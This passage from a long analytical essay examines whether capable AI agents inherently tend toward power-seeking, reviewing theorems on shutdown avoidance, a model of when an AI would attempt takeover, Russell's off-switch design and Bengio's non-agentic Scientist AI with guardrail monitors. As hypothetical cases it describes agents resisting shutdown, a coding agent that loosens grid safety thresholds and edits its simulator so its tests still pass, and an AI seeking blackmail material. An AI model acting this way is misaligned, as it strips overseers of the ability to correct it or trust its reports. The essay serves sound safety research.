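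The proof works by swapping rewards. If a goal makes shutdown the best outcome, exchanging the values of shutdown and A produces a goal that makes staying on best. Swaps with B and C produce two more. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on, which again gives three quarters.

The general theorem starts with any goal, or any probability distribution over goals, and covers every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set plus some extra outcomes, more of the shuffled goals favour the larger set than the smaller one. The exact share depends on the environment. An agent can never leave the shutdown state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their long-run average reward will tend to avoid it. In their Pac-Man example, the game stays over if a ghost catches the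 player, but a player who survives can reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Most goals therefore favour dodging the ghost, even though most are nothing like the game's real scoring system.

Real systems rarely act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which covers decision-makers that someone can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the prediction to trained systems, to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on.

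### Developers don't shuffle goals

"Most goals" in these theorems means most ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes, but developers don't choose an AI's goal at random. If nine in ten of the systems they built had goals that favoured shutdown, only one in ten would have a reason to resist it, even though three quarters of the possible goals would give a system that reason. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage a bad kind of power-seeking.

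The philosopher David Thorstad illustrates this objection with an example about himself in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He could help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If someone swapped the two values, he would be a robber. That doesn't mean he was lucky not to become one, because his upbringing didn't assign the values at random. He could also blackmail or murder her. Adding those options creates many more ways to shuffle his values so that he prefers a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

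Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe the options. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states in the small example, there are twelve outcomes, and three quarters of goals favour entering Dreamland.

We have to know what an agent cares about before we can count states. We could reasonably count the nine states as one, on the grounds that no sensible agent would care which dream it was having, but then we also have to ask whether the agent cares about the differences between A, B and C.

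A better argument for staying on relies on control rather than on counting goals. Suppose A, B or C will happen even if the agent shuts down, but the agent can choose which one if it stays on, instead of leaving it to chance. If the agent cares only about which of the three happens, staying on is at least as good for every possible goal, because the best outcome is never worse than a lottery that includes it. The two are equal only if every outcome in the lottery is equally good. *The Veto Variable* (2026) also avoids assuming anything about how goals are distributed. It treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, though it leaves open how large the disadvantage is.

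This argument has two weak points. It assumes that the agent cares only about results, and that staying on costs nothing.

### Gallow's biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow suggests that agents may care about more than results. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia that most wants to calculate digits of pi. Sia could pause to turn humanity's atoms into something more useful, but it might prefer not to interrupt the calculation. Gallow therefore gives a separate value to every complete course of events, including what Sia does along the way. He doubts that an AI's desires would be random, or that it must have desires at all, but he assumes both to see what follows.

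Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans with different expected consequences. Gallow finds three differences in how likely Sia is to prefer some plans over others, but only when there are more than two options.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose plans that leave less to chance. In one illustration, Sia chooses among three options that differ in this respect with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. With three options, no probability can fall below 25%.

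Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Two of the three possible results involve keeping its desires. If the values of the three results are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two thirds of the time.

The remaining bias is towards having more choices later. If Sia can take a prize today or wait for a different one tomorrow, and so on for many days, it will probably wait. This follows from the same counting as in the shutdown example, so Gallow and Turner's group agree about it, but they disagree about what it means. Gallow gives a case in which this bias leads away from survival. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the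 safe option immediately, while many begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires will usually choose roulette.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources, and notes that a bias can be real but very small. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very few will say either. Killing everyone also might not leave Sia, his hypothetical superintelligent agent, with more choices, since other people force it to make decisions.

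His results are a serious problem for anyone who concludes from complete ignorance about an agent's goals that catastrophe is likely. But Sia is unusual because its desires are independent across possible futures. How much it values a future with a million paperclips is unrelated to how much it values one with a million and one. Under goals that people would recognise, similar outcomes have similar value, and resources are useful because they bring about more of the same thing. Random desires therefore probably understate how much real agents would have in common. Turner's shuffling, meanwhile, ignores everything developers do to choose a goal. Neither method can estimate how often a trained system would seek power.

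### When a takeover is worth attempting

Gallow also objects to a step in Bostrom's original statement of the thesis, which moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will probably pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. Thorstad adds a further step. He separates three claims:

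- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently.

Most people want some money, but far fewer would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, and only that degree of power-seeking leads to catastrophe.

A rough model shows what else must be true for the first claim to imply the last. Let v be how well an agent can achieve its goal while leaving people in charge. On this scale, 1 is the best it could do with complete control, and 0 is what it gets if it tries to take control and fails. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the agent cares only about its goal, it should try when p is greater than v.

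An agent that already gets 95% of what it wants needs better than a 95% chance of success to make a takeover worth attempting. A paperclip maximiser with one factory produces almost nothing compared with what it could make from a galaxy, so even a small chance of success is enough. The agent that wants only 32 paperclips is almost certain it already has them, and would attempt a takeover only if the chance of failure were smaller than its remaining doubt about the count. A limited goal therefore helps a great deal while people can still fight back, but much less once an AI is almost certain to win.

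Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, reaches a compatible conclusion in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which partly defends the instrumental convergence thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. He finds some truth in the claim that agents tend to seek power, but shows that we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give. If one door leads to a choice between A and B and another to a choice between C and D, neither gives more power in a sense that holds for every goal, so we can't predict which door the agent will take without knowing what it wants. But if one option lets the agent bring about any outcome at all, it serves every goal that concerns only outcomes at least as well as any other option does. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which are the agents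 that people who worry about superintelligence have in mind.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who defend the argument from instrumental convergence, accept that Gallow's results hold if we are totally ignorant of an AI's goals. They respond by assuming more about the AI's circumstances. Companies might constantly destroy AIs and replace them with better models, take what the AIs produce, and frustrate most of their goals. These conditions make v low in the rough model, so agents would attempt a takeover even with a lower chance of success.

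One of their critics pointed out that countries also have conflicting goals and seek power, yet rarely try to wipe each other out. Cappelen and colleagues answer that peace between countries depends partly on deterrence, which works only when the two sides are roughly comparable. People might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful machine, in which case p in the model would be close to 1. But they need instrumental convergence to lower the probability that alignment succeeds by only a few percentage points, because they also give other reasons for pessimism.

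The model leaves out Thorstad's reason for not robbing banks, which is that he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Suppose an agent subtracts h from the value of a successful takeover because of the harm to people. It should now try only if p(1 − h) is greater than v. If v is 0.9 and h is 0.2, success is worth 0.8, so no chance of success is high enough. Without the concern for people, the same agent would attempt a takeover that had a 95% chance of success. An agent doesn't need perfect values to be safe by this standard, but it must care enough about the harm, and the lower v is, the more it must care.

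To support the view that AIs might care, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model recognised the objection, but a chatbot's description of what it would do is weak evidence of how a far more capable agent would behave when it had something to gain.

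Thorstad also argues that the power-seeking theorems fall well short of showing that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe. They show that many goals favour avoiding shutdown, but an agent could avoid shutdown without disempowering anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking has this effect. Under their definition of power, an agent that wanted to be in the best possible position to save whales would also be seeking power.

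### Whether a rational agent must keep its goal

A dangerous agent might not stay dangerous if it readily gave up its goals. Häggström argued that a paperclip-making AI would nearly always keep its goal. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*.

Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish between choosing good means to an end and choosing ends for good reasons. Instrumental rationality covers only the means. Suppose that a paperclip maker drops its goal on Tuesday. On Monday it was working towards the goal. On Wednesday it no longer wants paperclips, so it isn't failing to do anything that its goals require. They conclude that an agent that abandons its goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. Instrumental rationality therefore doesn't require an agent to keep its goal, though there may be other reasons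 to keep it.

The obvious reply is that the agent still wants paperclips when it decides whether to drop that goal. If it ranks its options by how many paperclips each will lead to, deleting the goal will come near the bottom. Sia, the agent in Gallow's example, chooses this way, so it usually keeps its desires.

But an agent might not compare its options that way. It could pursue whatever goal it has at the moment without caring whether it will have the same goal tomorrow. The idea of choosing effective means doesn't rule this out, so Southan, Ward and Semler seem to be right about what rationality requires.

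*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* does not show that real systems would let their goals change. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that AIs will probably judge the future by their present goals, because humans roughly do and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. A company that asks an agent to run a six-month project wants it to still be pursuing the project's goal in month five. If this is why AIs end up protecting their goals, they do so because of what people want to build.

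### One goal or many values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the complex systems researcher Francis Heylighen rejects the picture of an agent with a single goal that outweighs everything else, like the paperclip maker or the chess robot. He argues that living things keep many things within tolerable limits, such as temperature, hunger, safety and the company of others, instead of maximising a single quantity, and that separate mechanisms evaluate different parts of a situation.

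Heylighen argues that an intelligence with a single separate goal couldn't work in the real world, because it would have too many possibilities to evaluate. A chess game has about 30 possible moves at each turn and lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. That is more than there are particles in the universe, and chess is simple compared with life. He concludes that this difficulty, known as the frame problem, rules out the scenario in which all powerful agents converge on the same dangerous instrumental goals.

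The frame problem shows that no agent can maximise perfectly, but imperfect agents can still have instrumental goals. Stockfish, for example, can't examine 10⁸⁸ sequences of chess moves, but it beats every human, and it reliably protects valuable pieces because they are useful for winning in most positions. An agent doesn't have to find the best possible plan to notice that it can't finish its work if someone turns it off.

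Heylighen is more persuasive about having several values because, as Thorstad argues, an agent that cares about many things has more to lose from a ruthless plan. But the number of values matters less than what they are. A machine could care about profit, speed and elegant code, balance all three sensibly, and still place no value on human life.

Like several of the podcast guests, Heylighen also traces the desire to dominate to natural selection and expects AI to lack it. That is a reply to people who expect AI to share human ambitions, but not to Omohundro, whose chess robot has no goal except to win at chess. Heylighen describes an AI that tries to save its user's job and ends up looking for material to blackmail the boss. He thinks developers can train AI not to do such things, but his example still shows how a helpful goal can lead to a harmful step in a system that has no urge to dominate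 anybody.

### Accident or structure

Developers might be able to remove instrumental goals one at a time if those goals are accidents. But if they follow from having a goal at all, removing them may require removing something that people want the system to have. Fourie (2025) uses two of Aristotle's ideas to tell these possibilities apart in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*.

One is hypothetical necessity, or what must be true if some end is to come about. Anyone who wants a house needs something like bricks and beams, though nothing in their nature makes them become a house. The other is accident. A man goes to the market for vegetables and happens to meet someone who owes him money, who repays him. Both men had reasons for being there, but neither went to meet the other.

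Fourie thinks instrumental goals can arise in both ways. An AI's ends, like those of a bed, come from the people who make and use it. If they give a system a long-term objective in a setting where resources are limited, it may need to acquire resources to succeed, whether or not anyone asked it to. Other instrumental goals arise by chance, like the meeting at the market, when the training data, a user's request and the surrounding software combine in a way nobody anticipated. He concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals as features of the system rather than expect to eliminate them like bugs.

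The distinction is useful, but "necessity" is often too strong a word. Most goals don't need a planet's worth of resources the way a house needs some kind of building material, even if those resources would help. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as quickly as possible. Improving its own mind or stockpiling resources first would delay the delivery.

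Whether an agent needs to seek power also depends on its goal, how far ahead it plans and its surroundings, all of which people can change. Fourie suggests making agents plan over a shorter period, and the mathematics supports this, at least in simple cases. When the discount factor γ is 0, an agent cares only about its next reward. Turner and colleagues observe that, if each state's reward comes from the same distribution, such an agent is as likely to step towards a part of their small maze with few options as towards a part with many. Keeping options open becomes an advantage only when the agent looks further ahead.

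This remedy makes an agent less useful for a job that takes six months, because the agent plans only a few steps ahead. Companies want agents that can do such jobs. Whether people could get the same benefits from a system that isn't an agent is a separate question about design.

### Which sense of "inherent" survives

An agent that values human life enough could understand exactly how useful power would be and still leave people in charge. So instrumental convergence does not support the idea that a harmless superintelligence is a contradiction.

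The more serious claim, that a capable agent is dangerous with almost any goal, is defensible only in a narrower form. A capable agent is likely to be dangerous if it has long-term goals about the world, wants much more than it can get while people are in control, cares little about harming them, and has a good chance of winning a conflict with them. Many goals fit this description, including some that sound harmless, so even the narrower claim is alarming. But it doesn't cover nearly every construction k that gives a system a goal, which the inherent claim about D(c, k) requires.

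Greater capability makes every dangerous construction more dangerous, because a takeover is more likely to succeed. It also makes partial safeguards less reliable, as with the agent that wanted 32 paperclips. To that extent MIRI is right that the danger grows with intelligence. But what the agent wants, how far ahead it plans and how much it cares about people depend on how developers build it, so the construction-specific sense is the most defensible. Developers may still be unable to control these traits with the methods they have, and experiments on trained systems are better evidence about that than counting possible goals.

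## Design choices that may create or remove the danger

AI developers have to decide whether to give a system a fixed objective to optimise and whether to make it an agent. Stuart Russell has long argued against fixed objectives, and Yoshua Bengio wants to avoid building agents. If either of them has found a design that removes the danger while keeping the ability, then the danger depends on how the system is built.

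### A fixed objective

Russell calls the usual approach the "standard model". People write down an objective and give it to a machine, which looks for the actions that best achieve it. Fields outside AI use the same approach. For example, control engineers minimise a cost function and statisticians minimise an error. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that the approach is a mistake for very capable machines, because it is safe only if people state their objective completely and correctly, and they can't. While machines were weak, somebody could notice a badly chosen objective, reset the machine and try again.

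A misspecified objective is a stated target that differs from what its designers want. Russell points out that a machine pursuing such a target will often push the things the target omits to extremes, because doing so can gain a little more of what the target includes.

Suppose a machine has ten units of effort to divide between work that its owner measures and work that nobody measures. In a call centre, the owner might measure how many calls the machine answers but not whether it solves the callers' problems. The true value of the machine's work is √m + √u, where m is the effort spent on measured work and u is the effort spent on unmeasured work, so each extra unit of either kind adds less than the one before. The owner rewards the machine only for m.

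| | Measured effort (the reward) | Unmeasured effort | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Weak optimiser | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| Strong optimiser | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The even split is the best possible. A weak optimiser that gets only as far as 7/3 loses 2% of the value, while a strong one that reaches 10/0 loses 29%. The reward has the same flaw in both cases, but the loss grows as the optimiser becomes more competent. A machine that picked its split at random would average 4.22, so the strong optimiser does worse than chance, even though it would rank highest of the three in the owner's records.

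The damage a flawed reward does depends on what it leaves out. If the true value were m + u, every split would be equally good. The loss is large here because people need some of both kinds of work. The example also assumes that the owner never notices the problem, but a real call centre would get complaints and somebody would change the reward.

Language models have a similar problem. Developers reward them for answers that human raters approve of, but approval only partly measures truth. Bengio observes that text telling people what they want to hear often scores better than true text. The resulting flattery can harm a vulnerable user, but developers can see it and try to correct it.

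### Harm from competence

Most known cases of machines exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) works out conditions under which the result would be catastrophic. It studies objectives based only on outcomes, which it calls consequentialist. Such objectives are attractive because a developer can reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But the machine is then free to use methods that nobody would have approved.

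In one of their examples, a power company has a coding agent maintain the software that runs an energy grid, and rewards it for few outages and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because the grid shuts part of itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then edits the simulator so its code still passes. Both changes raise its reward, and together they make a disastrous blackout more likely. An agent that took random actions would be much safer, because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

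Marklund and colleagues use this contrast to define catastrophe. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximised a randomly chosen objective would rearrange the world to suit that objective, and people might not survive. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the value of the useless robot and the value of the superintelligent one. Because this definition is relative, the strong optimiser in the call centre would count as a catastrophe with the threshold at 4, even though nobody dies.

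Their main theorem has four important assumptions:

- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and finds the policy with the highest expected reward.
- How much people value one outcome reveals nothing about how much they value any other.
- How much people value outcomes has nothing to do with which outcomes turn out to be possible.

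Under these assumptions, an objective that avoids catastrophe has to contain at least a certain amount of information about what the designer wants:

I ≥ d(v, b) / p, where d(v, b) = v · log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))

- I is the information, in bits.
- v is the threshold for catastrophe, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1.
- b is roughly the value that a capable agent produces when its objective has nothing to do with what people want. (Formally, it is the average of that value plus half its standard deviation.)
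- p measures how achievable outcomes are. For each outcome, take the chance that a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. The highest of these figures is p.

The division by p reflects how many situations the designer has to prepare for. If outcomes fall at random into 1,000 groups, and only one group will turn out to be achievable, the designer doesn't know which one it will be. The objective therefore has to rank a good outcome first in a large share of the groups. If v is 0.5 and b is 0.01, this takes at least 2.3 bits per group, or 2,300 bits in total, which is less than a short paragraph of text. With a billion groups, the minimum is about 290 megabytes.

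A large company could collect 290 megabytes of text about people's preferences, though much of it would be repetitive. Marklund and colleagues reach a far higher figure for their coding agent. They say that describing a single outcome, the complete record of everything the agent will observe, might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. But d(v, b) depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to describe. If one outcome in a million were acceptable, 20 bits would be enough to select one. Acceptable outcomes may be rare enough to require terabytes, but the length of the record doesn't show that they are.

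The least realistic assumption is that values are unrelated, so that an agent that learned how much people hate one blackout would learn nothing about how much they would hate the next. The desires of Gallow's imaginary agent, Sia, were unrelated in the same way. Marklund and colleagues address this by grouping similar outcomes and letting the agent generalise perfectly within a group. They argue that this hardly helps if all the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together. It would help a great deal if some groups were broad. A capable agent could nearly always find some way to keep the lights on without hurting anyone, so if people valued all those ways equally, p would be close to 1 and a few bits might be enough.

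No real agent knows its environment exactly or always finds the best policy. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that today's industrial methods produce, but they point out that companies usually stop training early and freeze the model, so a deployed system isn't explicitly maximising anything. They leave to future work whether it may still behave as if it were. The theorem is therefore a warning about giving a fixed objective to a nearly perfect optimiser, which a superintelligence might come close to being.

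They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can provide, there is an objective that does better than uninformed behaviour, as long as the agent doesn't optimise it too hard and some uninformed policies would turn out better than others. In the call centre example, a machine that starts at 2/8 produces 4.24. Rewarding it for measured work raises its output until it reaches 5/5, and output falls below 4.24 only once it passes 8/2. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by keeping a model's behaviour close to that of an earlier version.

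These limits make a system less capable, so they don't give builders a safe superintelligence with a fixed objective. A system of that design becomes more dangerous as it becomes more competent. But fixing the objective in advance is a design choice, and Russell thinks builders should stop making it.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy people's preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and that it should learn about them from how people behave. He and his colleagues have shown that such a machine can have a reason to let people switch it off.

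Suppose a machine is deciding whether to delete some old files. It thinks there is a 70% chance that its owner would be pleased, which is worth 10, and a 30% chance that the owner would lose something important, which is worth −20. If it deletes the files at once, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it announces its plan and waits, the owner will stop it in the bad case, so the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Being stopped is useful to this machine because the owner knows something it doesn't, so the machine is an exception to the rule that shutdown obstructs almost any goal.

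The incentive weakens as the machine becomes more confident, and it weakens faster if people make mistakes. The right-hand column assumes that the owner makes the wrong decision 20% of the time:

| Machine's confidence that the owner would be pleased | Delete at once | Wait for an owner who never errs | Wait for an owner who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

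A machine that is 95% sure it is right, and whose owner sometimes makes mistakes, expects to do better by going ahead. That might be acceptable if it has understood its owner. If it has learned the wrong thing, it again has a misspecified objective, and now has a reason to ignore anyone who tries to correct it. Russell's design therefore needs the machine's uncertainty to be justified and to last as long as the machine could be wrong about something important. Nobody has shown how to guarantee this in a system as complicated as a modern neural network.

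The design avoids one assumption of the theorem because the machine's objective keeps changing after it starts work. Marklund and colleagues suggest a similar remedy. The designer could give feedback while watching the agent act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn from its surroundings what people want. They leave open whether this would prevent catastrophe.

A machine can also be unsure what an instruction means. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes that an AI checking a plan for safety should consider every plausible reading of the safety rules, not only the most likely one. If a reading with a 5% probability implies that the plan would kill people, the AI can reject the plan even though the readings that make up the other 95% permit it. This makes loopholes harder to exploit, because a plan has to be acceptable under more than one reading,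 but the check would also block some good plans.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Whether to build an agent is partly a separate choice from what objective to give it. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) says he thinks the greatest danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting without much supervision), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). He says only humans currently have all three at high levels.

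A Go program is very intelligent and plays autonomously, but it lacks generality because it can play only one game. A chatbot that only answers questions is general and fairly intelligent but has little autonomy. Aguirre would let developers build very capable systems of both kinds, which he calls "Tool AI", but not systems that are high in intelligence, generality and autonomy all at once. People could combine the tools into larger systems as long as they kept control of the whole, an idea similar to Drexler's services.

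Bengio's team analyses agency in terms of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. What Aguirre calls autonomy overlaps with both goal-directedness and affordances. He treats generality as separate from intelligence, while Bengio's team treats a narrow system as one whose intelligence developers have restricted. They agree that removing one of the properties they list should remove most of the risk of losing control.

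An AI system can be dangerous without autonomy or generality. The model that proposed toxic molecules, for example, had neither. Aguirre accepts that AI tools would be disruptive, but he expects people to be able to govern the risks, as they do with other powerful technologies.

A bigger difficulty is that autonomy is easy to add. In the same essay, Aguirre lists the abilities AI systems still lacked and estimates how developers would bring each one to human level. He gives a 90% probability that they would do this for agency by combining models with techniques that already existed. That fits Sienicki and Sienicki's point that autonomy can come from the software around a model. Whether a system remains a tool then depends on everyone who has access to it, as well as on whoever built it.

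### Prediction without goals

Bengio traces the goals of today's AI systems to how companies train them. Companies first train a model to imitate human writing, and it picks up patterns that reflect the writers' goals. They then reward it for solving problems, completing tasks and pleasing raters, which trains it to choose actions for their effects. After training ends, it still behaves as if its actions would be rewarded.

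In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe the Scientist AI, a system that takes a question and returns a probability. They want it to be "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in the effects of its answers.

Preparing the training data is a large part of the plan for the Scientist AI. If someone has written "AI will never surpass humans", a conventional model learns to produce sentences like that. The Scientist AI's data would instead record that a certain person wrote the sentence on a certain date, and the system would have to estimate separately whether the sentence is true. It could then learn that people lie, flatter and want to stay alive without learning to do any of this itself.

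During training, a component called the Explainer proposes explanations for why each piece of data exists. For a written claim, it must include the explanation that the claim is true. If hundreds of people in different towns report an eclipse, an actual eclipse explains all the reports at once, so that explanation becomes more probable. The system learns to favour short explanations that account for the data well.

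It also averages over explanations. Suppose two theories fit the results of a drug trial equally well, and the one in which the drug is harmless takes one bit less to write down. Each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability, so the harmless theory gets 2/3 and the other gets 1/3. If the other theory implies a 30% chance of serious harm, the system should report a 10% chance. A conventional network might settle on the harmless theory and report almost no risk, because nothing in the data requires it to keep both.

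Most importantly for safety, the training process never rewards the system for what happens after it answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. Developers would train on a fixed set of data and would not choose between versions of the system based on their results in the world. They could include those results in the data for a later system, but only as more facts to explain. The system could still predict the effects of its answers, but it wouldn't have learned to prefer some effects over others.

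An AI's hidden preferences could influence events through self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose a bank will fail if a trusted AI predicts that it will, because customers will withdraw their money, but will otherwise survive. Either prediction would be accurate, so a hidden preference could determine which one the AI makes. In LawZero's design, the system estimates what would happen after each possible answer. Ordinary code outside the system, which people can read and audit, then chooses between the answers by stated rules and withholds any whose estimated risk of harm is too high.

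### How much the safety proof covers

Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

Among predictors that fit the data about equally well, some share are dangerous before training favours any of them. R is the highest such share at any level of fit, and C is the most that training could multiply it. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C could be a trillion, the bound would be 1, which is no limit at all.

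They expect R to be tiny because a serious plot would require many coordinated errors. The predictor would have to underestimate the danger in question after question, and its answers would have to fit together. If a plot needed 30 wrong answers, each with an independent 10% chance, the probability of getting all 30 would be 10⁻³⁰.

The errors may not be independent, though, because a single hidden goal could produce all 30. Bengio and colleagues answer that the pattern of errors would still be rare before training, whatever caused it, and that nothing in training rewards it. Their argument therefore depends crucially on C. If pursuing goals made a system better at predicting, training might favour systems with goals even though nobody rewarded their consequences. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that training doesn't greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors.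 Bengio and colleagues give reasons for this assumption but don't prove it.

The guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Someone could make such an agent by repeatedly asking the predictor what a capable agent would do next and carrying out the answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises this problem and proposes having another copy of the Scientist AI check for dangerous questions and answers.

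The same paper requires any guardrail AI to be at least as capable as the system it checks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under standard cryptographic assumptions that judgement cannot in general be left to a weaker outside filter.

No full Scientist AI exists to test yet. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data preparation must achieve but don't provide a finished method. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These could show whether the approach works at a modest scale. It will take longer to find out whether it can match agents on the hardest problems, and a safe design that falls far behind them would not answer the question about superintelligence.

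### Whether hard problems require goals

MIRI doubts that anyone can build a superintelligence without goals. People often observed that ChatGPT-style systems didn't seem to pursue goals and that they were bad at long projects, and MIRI argues that these were the same shortcoming. To finish a long project in a world full of surprises, a system needs to be good at foreseeing and getting around obstacles, and to keep going when it meets them.

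Aguirre calculates that a system that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task correctly only about half the time, and a 200-step task only 0.2% of the time. Nobody can make every step perfect, so a system that reliably finishes long tasks must notice when something has gone wrong and find another way to the same result. MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean little more than this. The danger is that such a system may treat people as obstacles too. If its goal is to move a ball up a hill, for example, it may treat a person standing in the way as it would a wall.

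This argument is strong for systems that carry out long projects in the world, but it applies less clearly to a system that answers questions. MIRI defines goal-oriented behaviour as persistently changing the world to bring about a particular long-term outcome, and a predictor that returns a probability doesn't do that.

But some questions take a long project to answer. A researcher looking for a cancer treatment has to choose experiments, abandon dead ends and come back to old ideas. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) consider AI that does the equivalent of years of human research. They expect such a system to end up with goals its developers didn't intend, because of the abilities this work requires combined with the imprecision of training a system by its behaviour.

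Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that creative thought may require some agency. They would put that agency in code outside the predictor, where people can inspect it and the predictor can block its actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a system can design experiments from probabilities alone. For instance, the code could estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce uncertainty and recommend the one expected to reduce it most. People would then decide whether to run it.

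The chess engine Stockfish shows that a program can pursue a goal relentlessly without considering anything outside its task, and a program that searches for proofs might do the same. MIRI would need to show that this stops being possible when problems are hard enough to require broad knowledge of the world. That may be true of medical research, which depends on hospitals, patients and money, but it is much less obvious for pure mathematics.

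Coherence arguments give another, more abstract reason to expect goals. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defines a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Inconsistent preferences can waste resources. For example, someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with. A system under pressure to stop this kind of waste will tend to become more consistent. But the pressure can be weak, and it acts on systems that make trades or choices. Correcting a predictor's inconsistent probabilities makes it a better predictor without giving it a favoured outcome.

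MIRI cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that planned further ahead than earlier ones and was also more tenacious, as MIRI's view predicts. However, developers trained such models by rewarding success, which would make them both more capable and more tenacious even if a model could have one trait without the other. A better test would compare them with an equally capable system that never received such rewards, but nobody has built one.

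### Commercial demand for agents

Even if intelligence doesn't come with goals, companies may add them. MIRI gives this as a separate reason to expect a goal-driven superintelligence. It argues that customers will pay for AI that achieves long-term objectives, and that the leading companies are openly trying to build it. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, companies were already calling 2025 the "year of the agent". He thinks they want a large share of the world's roughly $100 trillion in annual output, much of which they can capture only by replacing workers, because an employer who buys a tool to make workers more productive still has to pay their salaries.

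Waiting for human approval also means losing more work as machines get faster. Aguirre's minimum picture of superintelligence includes many AI systems that each run at 100 times human speed. If one of them waits an hour for a person to approve its next step, it loses the equivalent of 100 hours of human work. A company whose competitor doesn't wait will be under pressure to remove the approval step, whatever its engineers think of the risk.

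A danger that comes from what customers want still depends on how systems are built, because people could choose differently, perhaps because a law required it. But a safe design needs to be useful enough for people to adopt, and LawZero's plans take account of this. Be Giant reports that the Scientist AI's first job will be to check the actions of other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block those that look too risky. Companies may find it easier to accept a guardrail than to give up their agents, but safety will then depend on the guardrail recognising what the agents are doing.

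## What experiments on trained systems show

Researchers can try to vary construction k and capability c separately only in existing AI systems, mostly language models. Their studies measure how often a model does something unwanted, which is only loosely related to the danger D(c, k). A model that cheats on half of its programming exercises may be less dangerous than one that misbehaves once in a million tasks.

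### How a language model gets its dispositions

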